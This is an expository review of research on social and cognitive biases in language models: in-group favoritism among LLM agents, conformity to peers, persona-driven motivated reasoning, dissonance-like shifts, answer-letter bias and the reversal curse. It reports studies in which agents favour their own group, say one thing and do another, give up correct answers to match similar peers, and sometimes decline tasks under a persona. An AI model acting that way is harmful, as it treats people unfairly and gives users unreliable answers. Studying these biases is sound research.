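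Hu and colleagues tested the influence of text by training 12 small models further on tweets by US Republicans and Democrats. Before this training, the models' "We are" sentences were 86% more likely to be positive and their "They are" sentences 83% more likely to be negative. Afterwards, the figures were 361% and 550%. They then repeated the training with the smallest GPT-2, leaving out some sentences. Removing half of the positive sentences about "us", or half of the negative ones about "them", made little difference. Removing all of both kinds brought both biases back to about the original model's level or below it.

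The experiment shows that changing the training text can create or remove this bias in a model's writing. But the models had already finished pretraining, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about how the bias originally arose.

Instruction tuning lowered out-group hostility but had no significant effect on in-group solidarity. Preference-tuned models scored lower on both, but the prompt may explain part of that difference, because these models were given a random sentence from the web before writing their own. The bias also appeared in real conversations. Chatbots' "They are" sentences were 57% more likely to be negative than their "We are" sentences, compared with 158% for users' sentences.

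### Giving the model a group

When a model completes "We are" with a kind sentence, this has no consequences for the model or anyone else. Later researchers put models into groups and had them make decisions about each other. They usually call these models agents, because the models act repeatedly and receive the results.

Lee (2026), in *Human-like in-group bias in instruction-tuned language model agents*, ran simulations with 20 agents, half labeled Kappa and half labeled Tilon. On each of 500 turns, one agent chose how to treat another, with options ranging from offering an alliance to criticizing. Fixed rules turned these choices into trust scores between 0 and 1. When the prompt hid the other agent's label, trust scores were about equal for both groups. When it showed the labels, agents in all six models treated their own group better, and their final trust scores were 0.014 to 0.100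 higher for their own group than for the other.

A rival to social identity theory attributes hostility between groups to competition for scarce resources. To test this, Lee rationed two of the friendly actions, cooperating and offering an alliance. The gap in trust didn't grow in any model, and it shrank in several. The rationing itself may have narrowed the gap, because it limited how often agents could cooperate, and cooperating raised trust more than any other action.

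Lee's agents saw both the labels and their own trust scores, which reflected how earlier turns had gone. The results therefore can't show how much of the favoritism came from the label and how much from experience.

### Separating the label from the history

*Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) measured the effects of group labels and past exchanges separately in fifteen OpenAI models and three Claude models. Each simulated society had eight agents in two groups with arbitrary names, such as Blue and Gold. For ten rounds, every agent divided ten points between one member of its own group and one member of the other. A log recorded what each agent gave and received, and from whom. Chen then asked the agents to make single decisions, varying whether the log and the labels were present. Chen measured favoritism as the points given to the in-group member minus those given to the outsider.

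In one version of the decision, the agent had to give away all ten points, and the prompt reminded it that it would receive nothing however it divided them. In the other version, the agent could keep any number of them.

The table shows how many points of favoritism the label added when agents had no history, and how many more the history added when giving was costly.

| Model | Label, free giving | Label, costly giving | History, costly giving |
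|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.23 | 1.84 | 3.77 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.24 | 4.36 | 5.57 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.57 | 2.25 | 7.75 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.62 | 2.73 | 4.45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.00 | −0.08 | 0.07 |

When giving was free, the group label alone had a large effect on most models, and GPT-5.6 Terra gave almost everything to its own group. When agents could keep points, the label's effect fell in all twelve OpenAI models where it had exceeded three points, from a median of about six points to about two. The history of play then mattered more, and its effect grew with the number of rounds and extended to strangers who had a group's label but had never played.

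GPT-6 Astra, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 divided the points almost evenly in both versions. Astra did so in 590 of its 592 replies. The newest models in the study therefore don't show the favoritism that a meaningless label produces in people, at least under these prompts.

Chen concludes that the label effect in earlier studies arose largely because the models gave up nothing by giving. But Tajfel's boys couldn't keep points for themselves either, so the version in which the giver gives up nothing is the one that resembles the human experiment. Chen had no human participants, so it is unclear whether people would also show less favoritism if giving left them with less.

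The measure also combines how much an agent gives away with how it divides that amount. Suppose an agent always gives its own group three times as much as the other. If it keeps six points, it gives 3 and 1, a gap of 2. If it keeps nothing, it gives 7.5 and 2.5, a gap of 5. The measure rises by three points even though the agent's preference hasn't changed. This matters because agents without a history kept between 3.4 and 8.7 points on average, depending on the model, while most agents with a history kept fewer than three. Some of the drop in the label effect, and some of the rise in the history effect, may reflect how much the agents gave away.

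When Chen rewrote the costly task in plain prose, the history effect in GPT-4.1 mini disappeared. In the nine stronger models, it remained above two points under all four wordings of the prompt.

### When the group favors the other side

Generosity can't explain the results of Chen's main experiment, because the favoritism changed direction. Chen replaced the ten rounds with one of four invented histories, then gave the agents the costly task. In the first history, each group favored itself. In the second, everyone split the points evenly. In the third, the agent's own group favored the other group. In the fourth, each group favored itself, but the teammate the agent now had to decide about had always been stingy to the agent, and the outsider had always been generous to it.

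| Model | Each group favored itself | Everyone split evenly | Own group favored the other | Stingy teammate, generous outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 5.97 | 1.15 | −5.04 | 4.31 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 8.96 | 0.24 | −9.01 | −8.85 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.61 | 0.02 | −6.72 | −7.51 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.74 | 0.03 | −5.91 | −4.80 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.83 | 0.00 | −3.23 | −4.02 |

Every model showed little or no favoritism when everyone had split evenly, and favored the other group when the agent's own group had done so. When a teammate had been stingy and an outsider generous, the eleven stronger OpenAI models rewarded the outsider, while the four smallest still favored the teammate.

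The results also explain why Astra and Sonnet 5.5 had looked impartial. Both split evenly from the first round of every live game, so they saw only even splits. When an invented history showed them players favoring their own groups, they did the same. Opus 5.5, by contrast, copied generosity toward the other group but showed little favoritism toward its own, even when everyone around it favored theirs.

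Chen calls this conformity to observed behavior, with an exception for individuals who have earned a different reputation. The agents may instead have been recalling the famous minimal-group experiment, which their training text almost certainly describes. Recall could explain the effect of a group label alone, but it can't easily explain the reversal, because the standard account of minimal groups doesn't predict that people will favor outsiders after watching their own group do so.

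Another possible explanation is that the agent was repaying how each group had treated it. In a history where each group favored itself, the agent's teammates had also been kind to the agent. In the reversed history, they had given it less than they gave the outsiders. An agent that simply rewarded whichever group had treated it better could produce much of the pattern, which is close to Yamagishi's explanation of favoritism in people.

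Chen tested part of this by showing agents only their own past choices, which had favored their group. Thirteen of the fifteen OpenAI models still favored it by at least 4.5 points, though that history contained no favors to repay, so they seem to have continued their own pattern. Astra favored its group by only 0.23 points, compared with 4.96 when it saw only other agents' choices, so repayment could still explain its behavior.

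### Humans as outsiders

In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) warn that if models can form groups with each other, they might come to treat people as outsiders. In their first experiment, they sorted 64 agents into two groups and had them choose from tables of payoffs like Tajfel's. The agents favored their own group but, reassuringly, the favoritism disappeared when the prompt described the other group as entirely human.

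Wang and colleagues report that the bias persisted when agents were unsure whether the others were human. They suggest that models have learned a rule to treat people fairly, but apply it only when they believe they are dealing with a person. If so, the danger to people would come from agents mistaking them for rival agents, which would harm them without showing a dislike of humans.

A different test measures whose answers models adopt. In a classic experiment by Solomon Asch, people judged the length of lines after hearing several others give the same wrong answer, and went along with it about a third of the time. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) adapted this for 12 open models. It showed each model seven participants agreeing on a wrong answer to a question about lines, science or logic. When the participants had no group, the model switched from its own answer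 to theirs 13.3% of the time. The table shows how often it switched when the participants had a group.

| Groups | Wrong answer from model's own group | Wrong answer from the other group |
|---|---|---|
| Blue and green teams | 16.4% | 4.2% |
| AI assistants and humans | 17.4% | 11.8% |
| Same and different model family | 16.4% | 6.9% |

The models followed other AIs more often than they followed people. They still gave human answers much more weight than answers from the other color team, and the small drop from 13.3% to 11.8% was not statistically significant. Soffer and colleagues suggest that training models to defer to people may keep them from discounting human opinions, or that models assume unlabeled participants are human, which would make the two conditions nearly the same. A model might also have a reason to trust AI assistants on science and logic questions, whereas team colors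 carry no information. Similar personas can have the same effect as a shared team. In *Truth or Tribe* (2026), agents accepted wrong answers more readily from peers who resembled them.

The effects were small compared with those in people. In a 1990 study by Abrams and colleagues, people followed a wrong answer 32% of the time when no groups were mentioned, 58% when it came from their own group and 8% when it came from another. People also conform far less when one other person gives the right answer, only about 5.5% of the time in Asch's experiments. The models did not show this drop. When the wrong majority came from their own group and the one correct participant came from the other, they followed the majority more often, in 21.4% of cases.

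Asking the models to reason before answering halved their conformity, to 6.7%, when the participants had no group. It also removed most of the group effects, though small ones remained for the colored teams. As with belief bias, a model can look more human when it answers immediately than when it reasons first.

Labels can also divide models that share a goal. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) had teams of 9 to 25 agents from several companies play games, such as electing a leader, in which the team succeeded or failed together. When agents could see which model family each teammate belonged to, they split into factions by family. Labeled teams succeeded in 81% of games, compared with 96% for unlabeled teams, and used 55% more tokens on average.

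The factions followed the labels even after the researchers shuffled the names, so that a Qwen model might be labeled Gemma. Factions also formed around color names, and they disappeared when the researchers hid the labels. The agents evidently weren't recognizing models from their own family. They may have gone by the labels because these were the most obvious thing to use in a vote with no other grounds for choosing.

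### Preferring text written by models

Models can also favor text written by other models when it isn't labeled as such. In a 2025 article, Laurito and colleagues had models choose between consumer products, academic papers and films based on descriptions written by either a person or a language model. The models tended to choose the option that a model had described. If companies use models to screen applications or pick suppliers, people who do their own writing could be at a disadvantage.

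Models that grade answers also tend to rate their own above comparable ones. As Del Giudice and colleagues recount, some researchers link this to a model's ability to recognize its own writing. Others argue that models prefer text they find easy to predict, which their own text usually is. If the second explanation is right, the preference is for a style, and a person who wrote like a model would benefit too. The preference would then not closely resemble group loyalty, since Tajfel's boys knew nothing about each other except who belonged to which group.

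### Identity or conformity

An agent that identified with its group should keep some loyalty to it after being assigned to another. Chen tested this by moving agents to a new group and having them divide ten points between two strangers, one from the old group and one from the new. Agents favored the new group in 14 of the 15 OpenAI models. Terra gave the new group's member almost all the points, though its answers usually still stated a preference for the old group.

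Agents' statements about loyalty predict their behavior poorly in other ways too. In one experiment, the other group excluded, blamed and robbed the agent's group for five rounds, and a neutral third group was available. GPT-4.1 never said it would leave, but it accepted every time Chen offered to let it leave in exchange for three of its ten points.

Other results look more like attachment. Chen gave agents 2,304 free chances to change groups, including some to move from a poor group to a rich one, and they hardly ever accepted. Social identity theory predicts that people, by contrast, will move up when nothing stops them. The agents mostly said they stayed because their group had treated them well. One wrote that members had "consistently reciprocated my support", which again suggests repayment.

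Chen's experiment on betrayal is harder to interpret. Two members of Terra's group mistreated it while the others went along. Fifteen rounds after the mistreatment ended, Terra favored its group by 2.3 points if nothing else had happened, 6.1 if the offenders had apologized, 6.9 if they had returned the points, and 9.3 if the rest of the group had publicly reprimanded them. Chen reads this as conformity, because a reprimand shows what the group approves of. But a person who identified with the group would probably also be reassured most by seeing the others take their side.

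When a member won a prize and shared it, agents became more generous to that member but not to the rest of the group. Chen had predicted that they would become more generous to the whole group, on the assumption that agents follow what they see their group do. Chen suggests that agents learn a norm from repeated behavior but learn a reputation from a single act. Several of the models were also more lenient toward an offender in their own group than toward an outsider who did the same thing, whereas people are often harsher on the insider.

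On balance, favoritism in these agents seems to come more from following examples and repaying kindness than from identifying with a group. It may still resemble the human bias, because psychologists disagree about whether people need to identify with a group to favor it. Tajfel first proposed that the boys in his experiments were following a social norm of favoring one's own side.

The favoritism reversed after ten rounds of contrary examples, which counts against reading it as a value that the models absorbed from people. A value should not reverse so quickly, and a system trained to continue text tends to carry on a pattern in its prompt whether or not groups are involved. Opus 5.5's reluctance to favor its side when everyone else did is the best candidate for a disposition of the model's own. This reluctance is the opposite of the human bias, so it more likely came from later training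 than from imitating people, although Chen did not test its source.

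## Motivated reasoning and assigned identities

Belonging to a group can change how people judge evidence as well as how they treat each other. Motivated reasoning means weighing evidence to reach a conclusion that suits one's identity or wishes. Language models have shown little clear sign of it when the prompt gives them no identity, and more when the prompt assigns them one.

### Two goals in reasoning

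People engage in motivated reasoning when they look for ways to keep an answer they already want instead of trying to find out what is true. Harvard Gazette's *Can AI be as irrational as we are* (2025) quotes the psychologist Mahzarin Banaji on smokers who learn of the dangers of smoking. Instead of quitting, they are likely to find fault with the evidence or remember a 90-year-old grandmother who chain-smokes.

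A single opinion rarely reveals which goal produced it. A Democrat who supports a law because Democratic leaders do may be acting out of loyalty, but may also have good reason to trust those leaders. In a 2014 experiment, Bolsen, Druckman and Cook therefore varied people's goals as well as their information. About 1,070 people read a summary of a 2007 US energy law and rated their support for it from 1 to 7. Some versions said the reader's own party backed the law, and others mentioned the other party, both parties or neither. The researchers told some participants that they would later have to justify their party affiliation, and others that they would have to justify their opinion of the law.

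People who expected to defend their party affiliation agreed with their party more than the control group did. Expecting to defend their opinion had no such effect. The first result suggests that party loyalty influenced their answers, because a reminder about party adds no information about an energy law.

### Four political studies without a persona

Pate, He and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, gave this experiment and three similar ones to ten models from five developers. The original studies had 8,558 participants in total, and their topics included fracking, oil drilling, immigration and tax cuts. The models received the same information and questions as the human participants and were assigned no persona.

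The paper uses "base" to mean only that the prompt gave a model no identity. Developers had tuned all ten models to answer requests, so the results are not direct evidence about pretrained models.

Pate and colleagues used Kendall's τ to measure how closely models and people agreed on which conditions in an experiment drew more support. Leaving ties aside, τ is the share of pairs of conditions that both ranked in the same order minus the share they ranked in opposite orders, so 1 means complete agreement and 0 means no relationship. They found no strong positive correlation in any model. The highest was 0.53, for GPT-4o mini on the energy law, which means about 76% of pairs were in the same order. Only three of the 22 correlations they could calculate were statistically significant.

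There were fewer than the intended 40 correlations because models often declined to answer, sometimes on the grounds that an AI has no opinions on such issues. The researchers excluded a model from an analysis if more than 10% of its answers were missing in any condition. They excluded Claude Haiku 4.5 from all four studies. On the energy law, Claude 3 Haiku had many missing answers only when the prompt told it to expect to justify its party affiliation.

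Pate and colleagues also asked five of the models to explain their reasoning. The models then gave many more answers but did not match people any more closely. Of the 17 correlations from this test, the only significant one was negative, so the missing answers probably do not fully explain the mismatch.

The models did not reason like partisans, but that doesn't mean they reasoned accurately. In two of the studies, people and models also rated the strength of arguments for and against a policy. People's support for the policy closely followed their ratings, with a τ of 0.79 in one study and 0.90 in the other. The link was weaker in every model, and most models did not reliably rate the strong arguments above the weak ones.

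### Limits of the comparison

Most of the ten models were small or inexpensive versions, and none was a leading model in 2026. In the study of fracking and carbon nanotubes, their answers supported the technology under almost every condition, so there was little variation to compare with that in people's answers.

The finding of "no strong correlation" also depends partly on the measure. Kendall's τ usually gives lower numbers than the more familiar Pearson correlation. For normally distributed data, a τ of 0.53 corresponds to a Pearson correlation of about 0.74, which many researchers would call strong. GPT-4o mini's result on the energy law looks more humanlike by that measure, but the many correlations near zero would still be weak.

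Where the original studies reported results by party, Pate and colleagues compared the models only with Democrats, because most models lean left. But a left-leaning model without a persona doesn't belong to a party, and the energy experiment worked by reminding people of the party they belonged to. The test may have found no motivated reasoning because the models had no party loyalty to motivate it.

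Giving the models an identity did not produce the human pattern either. The researchers repeated the fracking and nanotube study with detailed personas that included age, income, ideology and party. The models' answers changed, but every correlation with the human results was below 0.24. This study was a poor test of party loyalty because it examined how people react when someone casts doubt on the science and included no party endorsements. The energy experiment would have been a better test, but its published results lacked the demographic data needed to build matching personas.

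### Siding with a similar peer

Personas have a clearer effect when an agent must decide whom to believe. In *Truth or Tribe*, a subject agent receives a short persona, such as a 35-year-old software engineer who values evidence. It answers a factual question alone, then sees the answers of two other agents, one with a similar persona and one with a different one, and answers again.

In the main test, both peers gave wrong answers. Among cases where the subject had first answered correctly, the researchers counted how often it switched to each peer's answer. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, GPT-4o switched to the more similar peer's answer more often. The difference was 4 percentage points when the two peers were about equally similar to the subject, and 21 points when one was almost identical to it and the other unrelated.

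In another test, one of the peers gave the correct answer. The table shows how often the subject's final answer was correct on MMLU-Pro when the peers differed most.

| Model | Both peers wrong | Only the dissimilar peer right | Only the similar peer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52.8% | 58.0% | 87.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 61.5% | 60.2% | 86.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 28.1% | 49.8% | 86.1% |

GPT-4o was wrong 42% of the time when the similar peer was wrong and the dissimilar one was right, although it might have missed some of these questions anyway. A correct answer from the dissimilar peer hardly helped GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3.

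Similarity mattered less when there was only one peer. GPT-4o gave up a correct answer for a wrong one 38% of the time when the peer was similar and 31% of the time when the peer was dissimilar. Across three models and six sets of questions, this gap ranged from 2 to 12 percentage points, and most of the harm came from being given a wrong answer, whether or not the peer was similar.

Some of the favoritism could be a judgment about expertise. In the paper's sample prompt, the software engineer hears from a data scientist and an artist, and trusting the data scientist on a technical question would be reasonable. This effect may partly average out over many personas, since an artist's most similar peer would often be another artist. The favoritism was stronger in subjects where the model had less knowledge. The researchers interpret this as relying more on identity, but clues about which peer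 knows the answer are also more useful when the model is uncertain.

Hiding the peers' descriptions brought the favoritism close to zero. The researchers also tried three prompts on GPT-4o that left the descriptions visible, and all three reduced it. One made the agent argue for and against each answer, and another had it imagine the views of a logician and a skeptic. The simplest prompt, which worked best, told the agent that it was acting as the persona but must still judge facts objectively.

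The agent may have treated its persona as an instruction about how to judge facts, and stopped doing so when given a different instruction. But the remedy's success doesn't prove that the favoritism was only an act, because similar instructions can work on people. In the human study of fracking and nanotubes, encouraging accuracy was one method that helped people resist politicized claims about science. The standard prompts in *Truth or Tribe* also forbade the agents to write out their reasoning. In the tests with colored teams and wrong majorities, reasoning removed most of the group effects.

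### Personas that lowered test scores

A persona can change a model's answers even when the task has nothing to do with identity. In *Bias Runs Deep*, Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) gave four models 19 personas based on race, gender, religion, disability and politics, and tested them on 24 sets of questions in subjects such as mathematics, law and physics. ChatGPT-3.5 scored 33% lower on average as a physically disabled person than as an able-bodied one. In that model, 80% of the personas showed a significant drop on at least one set of questions, compared with 42% in GPT-4 Turbo, the least affected model.

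When asked directly, ChatGPT-3.5 denied that disability affects mathematical ability, but when told to answer as a physically disabled person, it sometimes replied that such a person couldn't do calculations. These refusals made up 58% of its errors with that persona. Telling it to avoid stereotypes made little difference, but giving the persona relevant expertise, such as making the disabled person a lawyer for legal questions, helped considerably.

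One prompt told the model to "closely mirror the knowledge and abilities of this persona". The model could answer many of these questions without a persona, so the lower scores reflect assumptions, often prejudiced, about what such a person could do. These results are now mainly of historical interest, but they show why a lower score under a political persona does not by itself prove motivated reasoning. ChatGPT-3.5 did worse on some mathematics questions as a Trump supporter than as an Obama supporter, even though the answers to college mathematics questions favor neither side. To count as motivated reasoning, the errors would have to favor the persona's side.

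### GPT-4o's essays about Putin

People sometimes change their views to fit what they have done. Someone who writes an essay against their own opinion often moves toward the essay's position, mainly if they believe they chose to write it. According to the theory of cognitive dissonance, this happens because the mismatch between belief and action is uncomfortable, and changing the belief relieves the discomfort. If an employer ordered the essay, the order explains the action, so the writer can keep the belief.

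Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Kernels of Selfhood*, tested for this effect in GPT-4o. The model wrote a positive or negative essay about Vladimir Putin, or an unrelated one about statistics. It was then told to ignore the essay and rate Putin's leadership using its broad knowledge. Its ratings still moved strongly in the direction of the essay.

A second experiment, with 900 runs, varied whether GPT-4o appeared to have a choice. Some prompts ordered it to write a particular essay, while others said it could choose freely but that one kind would be more useful. Ratings after positive and negative essays differed by 1.76 standard deviations when the model was given orders and by 2.32 when it had a nominal choice. The essays' quality, as rated by Claude 3.5, did not explain the difference. Lehr and colleagues concluded that GPT-4o has a functional counterpart of a humanlike self,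 but left open how closely the process resembles the human one.

About three quarters of the shift was present even when GPT-4o was ordered to write the essay, a condition in which people usually show little or no shift. Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, offer a simpler explanation for the basic shift, which is that the model generally tends to follow earlier text. They repeated the first experiment three times and included versions in which the user supplied the essay. GPT-4o's ratings followed the essay whoever had written it, and dissonance can't explain a shift caused by someone else's essay.

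They did not repeat the experiment on choice, so their results do not explain the extra effect of choice. Lehr and colleagues answered in *Reply to Cummins et al* (2025) that new data contradict the criticism. They also said they had claimed only that GPT-4o mimics dissonance, not that it is sentient.

The effect of choice doesn't require a self either. A person who freely agrees to praise a politician probably likes that politician more than someone who was ordered to do it. A model that had learned this from text would rate the politician more favorably after a free choice. Researchers could test this explanation by describing a stranger who either chose to write the essay or was required to, and asking GPT-4o to predict the stranger's ratings. If the predictions showed the same pattern, GPT-4o's own ratings would be weak evidence of anything like a self.

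### Knowing how partisans reason

A persona can work much like an instruction. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) ran Asch's line-judging experiment on Llama 3.3 70B with prompts that named the experiment. The model followed the wrong majority in 0.4% of trials, but in 46% when one added sentence described it as warm, cooperative and keen on group harmony. Bose notes that this sentence nearly describes the behavior being measured. The rate fell to 3.8% when invented symbols replaced the lines, so the sentence had a large effect mainly on the textbook version of the experiment.

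To predict what partisans write, a model has to learn something about how they reason. When a prompt assigns it a partisan persona, the model can use that knowledge without being partisan itself. Motivated reasoning that appears only with a persona is therefore weak evidence that the model has absorbed partisan values from its training data.

Human loyalties also depend on circumstances. The energy experiment strengthened party loyalty just by reminding people of their party, so needing a cue doesn't by itself make a model unlike people. But the participants belonged to their parties before and after the experiment, whereas a prompt can make the same model a Democrat in one conversation and a Republican in the next. On the role-playing account of models, even the default assistant is a character of this kind, though a more stable one.

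If models have a political side of their own, it is more likely to be reflected in the left-leaning opinions they express without a persona. These opinions would involve motivated reasoning only if models accepted weak evidence for left-leaning conclusions while rejecting equally good evidence for right-leaning ones. Pate and colleagues' comparison with Democrats found no consistent sign of partisan reasoning, but it did not directly test for this difference, and stronger models might behave differently.

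## Biases that people do not have

Psychologists designed most of the experiments described so far to catch human errors, so these experiments can miss errors that only models make. Cheung and colleagues, for example, found the tendency to answer "no" because they reworded their dilemmas. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) suggest looking for such errors more deliberately, by starting from what a model learned to do in training. They compare this to explaining human back pain, which comes partly from walking upright on a spine that evolved for four legs. Language models learned to predict the next word of internet text, so they should struggle with tasks that conflict with that training.

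### Favoring a letter

A model's answer to a multiple-choice question can depend on the letters attached to the options. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) gives an example from Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model. The question was what type of energy a radiator gives off, and the options were heat, light, solar and electrical. The model correctly chose A, heat. When the researchers moved heat to B, C and D in turn, the model still chose A, which now stood for electrical, solar or light energy.

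The correct answer, heat, still received 44%, 44% and 32% of the probability in the three new orders, and the option at A received nearly all the rest. A wrong option that received almost no probability lower in the list therefore became the model's first choice when it was moved to A.

To answer a multiple-choice question, a model has to produce a letter, and each letter has some probability of its own, whatever option it stands for. According to *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, earlier research found that the letters affect models' answers more than the options' positions do. But position matters too. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) had models write multiple-choice questions. Llama models tended to put the right answer at A, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models at B, and Gemini models at B or C. When the options had no letters, the models put the right answer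 first more often. If all the models had picked up one habit from human test writers, models from different companies would probably put the right answer at the same letter more often.

In 2023, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka reported that reordering the options in multiple-choice questions could change a model's score by 13% to 85%. The average scores of recent models change much less. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) tested whether three models could answer 400 legal questions from the options alone. Placing the right answer in each of the four positions and averaging the results changed the models' accuracy by at most 2.2 percentage points.

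However, a stable average can hide many changed answers. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) used questions about social stereotypes that included "unknown" as an answer option. Using one order of the options instead of all three changed the measured rate of "unknown" answers by only 0.21 percentage points. But on 7.8% of the questions, the model switched between "unknown" and a definite answer when only the order changed. Most of these switches canceled out in the average. The bias has shrunk, but it may still affect anyone who relies on a single answer.

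### Misspelled survey questions

People's answers to surveys also depend on the form of the question. People tend to agree with whatever statement they read and to favor options near the top of a written list. In *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether models respond to the same changes in form as people and ignore the same ones.

One study took multiple-choice questions from a Pew Research survey panel and paired originals with altered versions, making 2,578 pairs. Some alterations, such as reversing the options, are known to shift people's answers. Others only added spelling mistakes, as in "do you tihnk sicence has made life eaiser". A humanlike model would change its answers in the first case but not in the second.

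None of the nine models matched the human pattern, and all of them changed their answers significantly in response to misspellings. The pretrained version of Llama 2 70B came closest, but misspellings still affected its answers on three of the five groups of questions.

Llama 2's chat versions, which had gone through RLHF, were less sensitive than the pretrained versions to the changes that sway people, and more sensitive to misspellings. In the 29 comparisons where misspellings significantly affected both versions, the chat version shifted more in 23, and its shifts were 81% larger on average. RLHF seems to have made these models less humanlike in both respects. People are easier to sway when they are unsure of their opinion, but in seven of the nine models, uncertainty had no clear relationship with the size of the shift.

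The study's main weakness is that it had no human participants. The evidence that people can cope with these misspellings comes from research on reading, and someone who can read a scrambled sentence might still answer it carelessly. As Tjuatja and colleagues note, Webson and Pavlick made a similar assumption about people, which their own later tests showed to be false. They had found that models did surprisingly well with irrelevant or misleading instructions, and assumed that people would not.

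This sensitivity probably comes from how software splits text into tokens. A common word is usually a single token, but a misspelled one breaks into several unusual pieces, so a change that a reader hardly notices can greatly alter the model's input. Capital letters can have a similar effect. When McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to multiply three-digit numbers, it was right 46% of the time when the numbers were written in digits, 39% when they were written in words, and 17% when the words were in alternating capitals.

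Newer models may be less sensitive to wording. In Mikaelson and colleagues' tests of 2026 models, rewording barely affected choices between gambles and sure amounts. This improvement may not extend to surveys, because a model can calculate the value of a gamble regardless of the wording but cannot calculate whether science has made life easier.

### Answers that are rare as text

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. You decode a message by moving every letter back by the same number. This method works equally well for any shift and any message.

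GPT-4 was better at decoding messages whose letters had been shifted 13 places along the alphabet than messages shifted 12 places. In one of McCoy and colleagues' examples, the message was "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." GPT-4 decoded it correctly when the shift was 13, but when the shift was 12 it answered, "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." A shift of 13 is over 100 times as common in internet text as a shift of 12, partly because people use it to hide spoilers.

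GPT-4's accuracy also depended on how probable the message was. With a shift of 13, it decoded 51% of ordinary sentences, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" but only 13% of improbable word sequences, such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?"

McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule. The probability of an output given an input is proportional to

P(input | output) × P(output).

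The first factor is how well the output fits the coded message, and the second is how common the output is as text. Only one output fits a coded message exactly, so the second factor should make no difference unless the model's knowledge of the cipher is imperfect.

Suppose the coded message ends in "bjy", which stands for "owl". A model that has learned the cipher imperfectly might treat "bjy" as 20 times more likely to stand for "owl" than for "own". But after the words "building a bridge of their", "own" might be 1,000 times more likely than "owl". The odds then favor "own" by 1,000 ÷ 20, or 50 to 1, and the model writes the familiar phrase. A model that had learned the cipher perfectly would give "own" no chance of producing "bjy", so the familiarity of the phrase would not matter. McCoy and colleagues claim only that a model's behavior should resemble the result of this calculation,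 not that the model carries it out.

The same thing happens with counting. GPT-4 correctly counted a list of 30 letters but also answered 30 for a list of 29. The number 30 is much more common in text than 29. Larger numbers are usually rarer, so McCoy and colleagues checked whether size explained the errors. GPT-4's accuracy at counting characters correlated at 0.88 with how often a number appears in text and at 0.76 with its size. It was better at counting to 100 than to some smaller but rarer numbers, such as 59.

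Training models to reason reduced these errors but did not remove them. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. On the cipher, o1's accuracy still ranged from 47% for the least probable messages to 92% for the most probable.

The gap between common and rare tasks had mostly closed, but it reappeared when the tasks were harder. For example, o1 sorted words into alphabetical and reverse alphabetical order about equally well, but did better on alphabetical order when all the words began with the letter i. It also sometimes used more tokens on the rarer task to reach about the same accuracy. It correctly formed acronyms from the first letters of words 100% of the time and from the second letters 99.9% of the time, but used far more tokens on the second letters.

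There is less evidence on later models, and it comes from harder puzzles in which the solver doesn't know the code. *ALICE* (2025) shows GPT-5 dropping a letter from a coded word to make a plausible solution fit. In *Rashid* (2026), GPT-5.1 received coded Hindi, Telugu, Turkish and French text and consistently guessed that the original was English. In both cases, the model chose a likely answer over the one the evidence supports. These errors suggest that the bias persists on tasks a model can't yet do reliably, although many people would fail at these puzzles too.

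### Facts learned in one direction

Someone who learns that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space can also answer the question "Who was the first woman in space?" Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found in *The Reversal Curse* that a model trained on the statement may be unable to answer the question.

The researchers invented facts, such as that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*, so that no model could have seen them. They then trained the largest GPT-3 model further on 30 phrasings of each fact, all with the name and the description in the same order. The table shows how often the model answered correctly.

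| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

Berglund and colleagues tested whether the model had learned the reversed fact but failed to output it, by comparing the probabilities it assigned to different names. After training on names followed by descriptions, the model gave the correct name no higher a probability than a random one.

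The failure arises when a model learns the fact in training. A model such as GPT-4 easily reverses the sentence when it is in the prompt, so the failure isn't an inability to reason about identity. Training a model to predict "Abyssal Melodies" after "Uriah Hawthorne" changes its output when it is given the name, but doesn't reward it for producing the name when it is given the title.

Other kinds of training reduce the problem. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80% accuracy on one reversal task for GLM, a model that learns by filling in gaps in text, and 0% for Llama. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues improved performance on reversal tasks by also training models on text with the word order reversed. They note that ordinary pretraining doesn't solve the problem even with trillions of tokens,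 because most facts appear rarely and may never appear in both orders.

Berglund and colleagues also found signs of the problem when they tested GPT-4 on real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time. Given the parents it had named, it could identify the celebrity child only 33% of the time, even though one correct answer in ten tries counted as a success. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Pfeiffer's son. This is weaker evidence than the experiment with invented facts because the researchers didn't know what was in GPT-4's training data.

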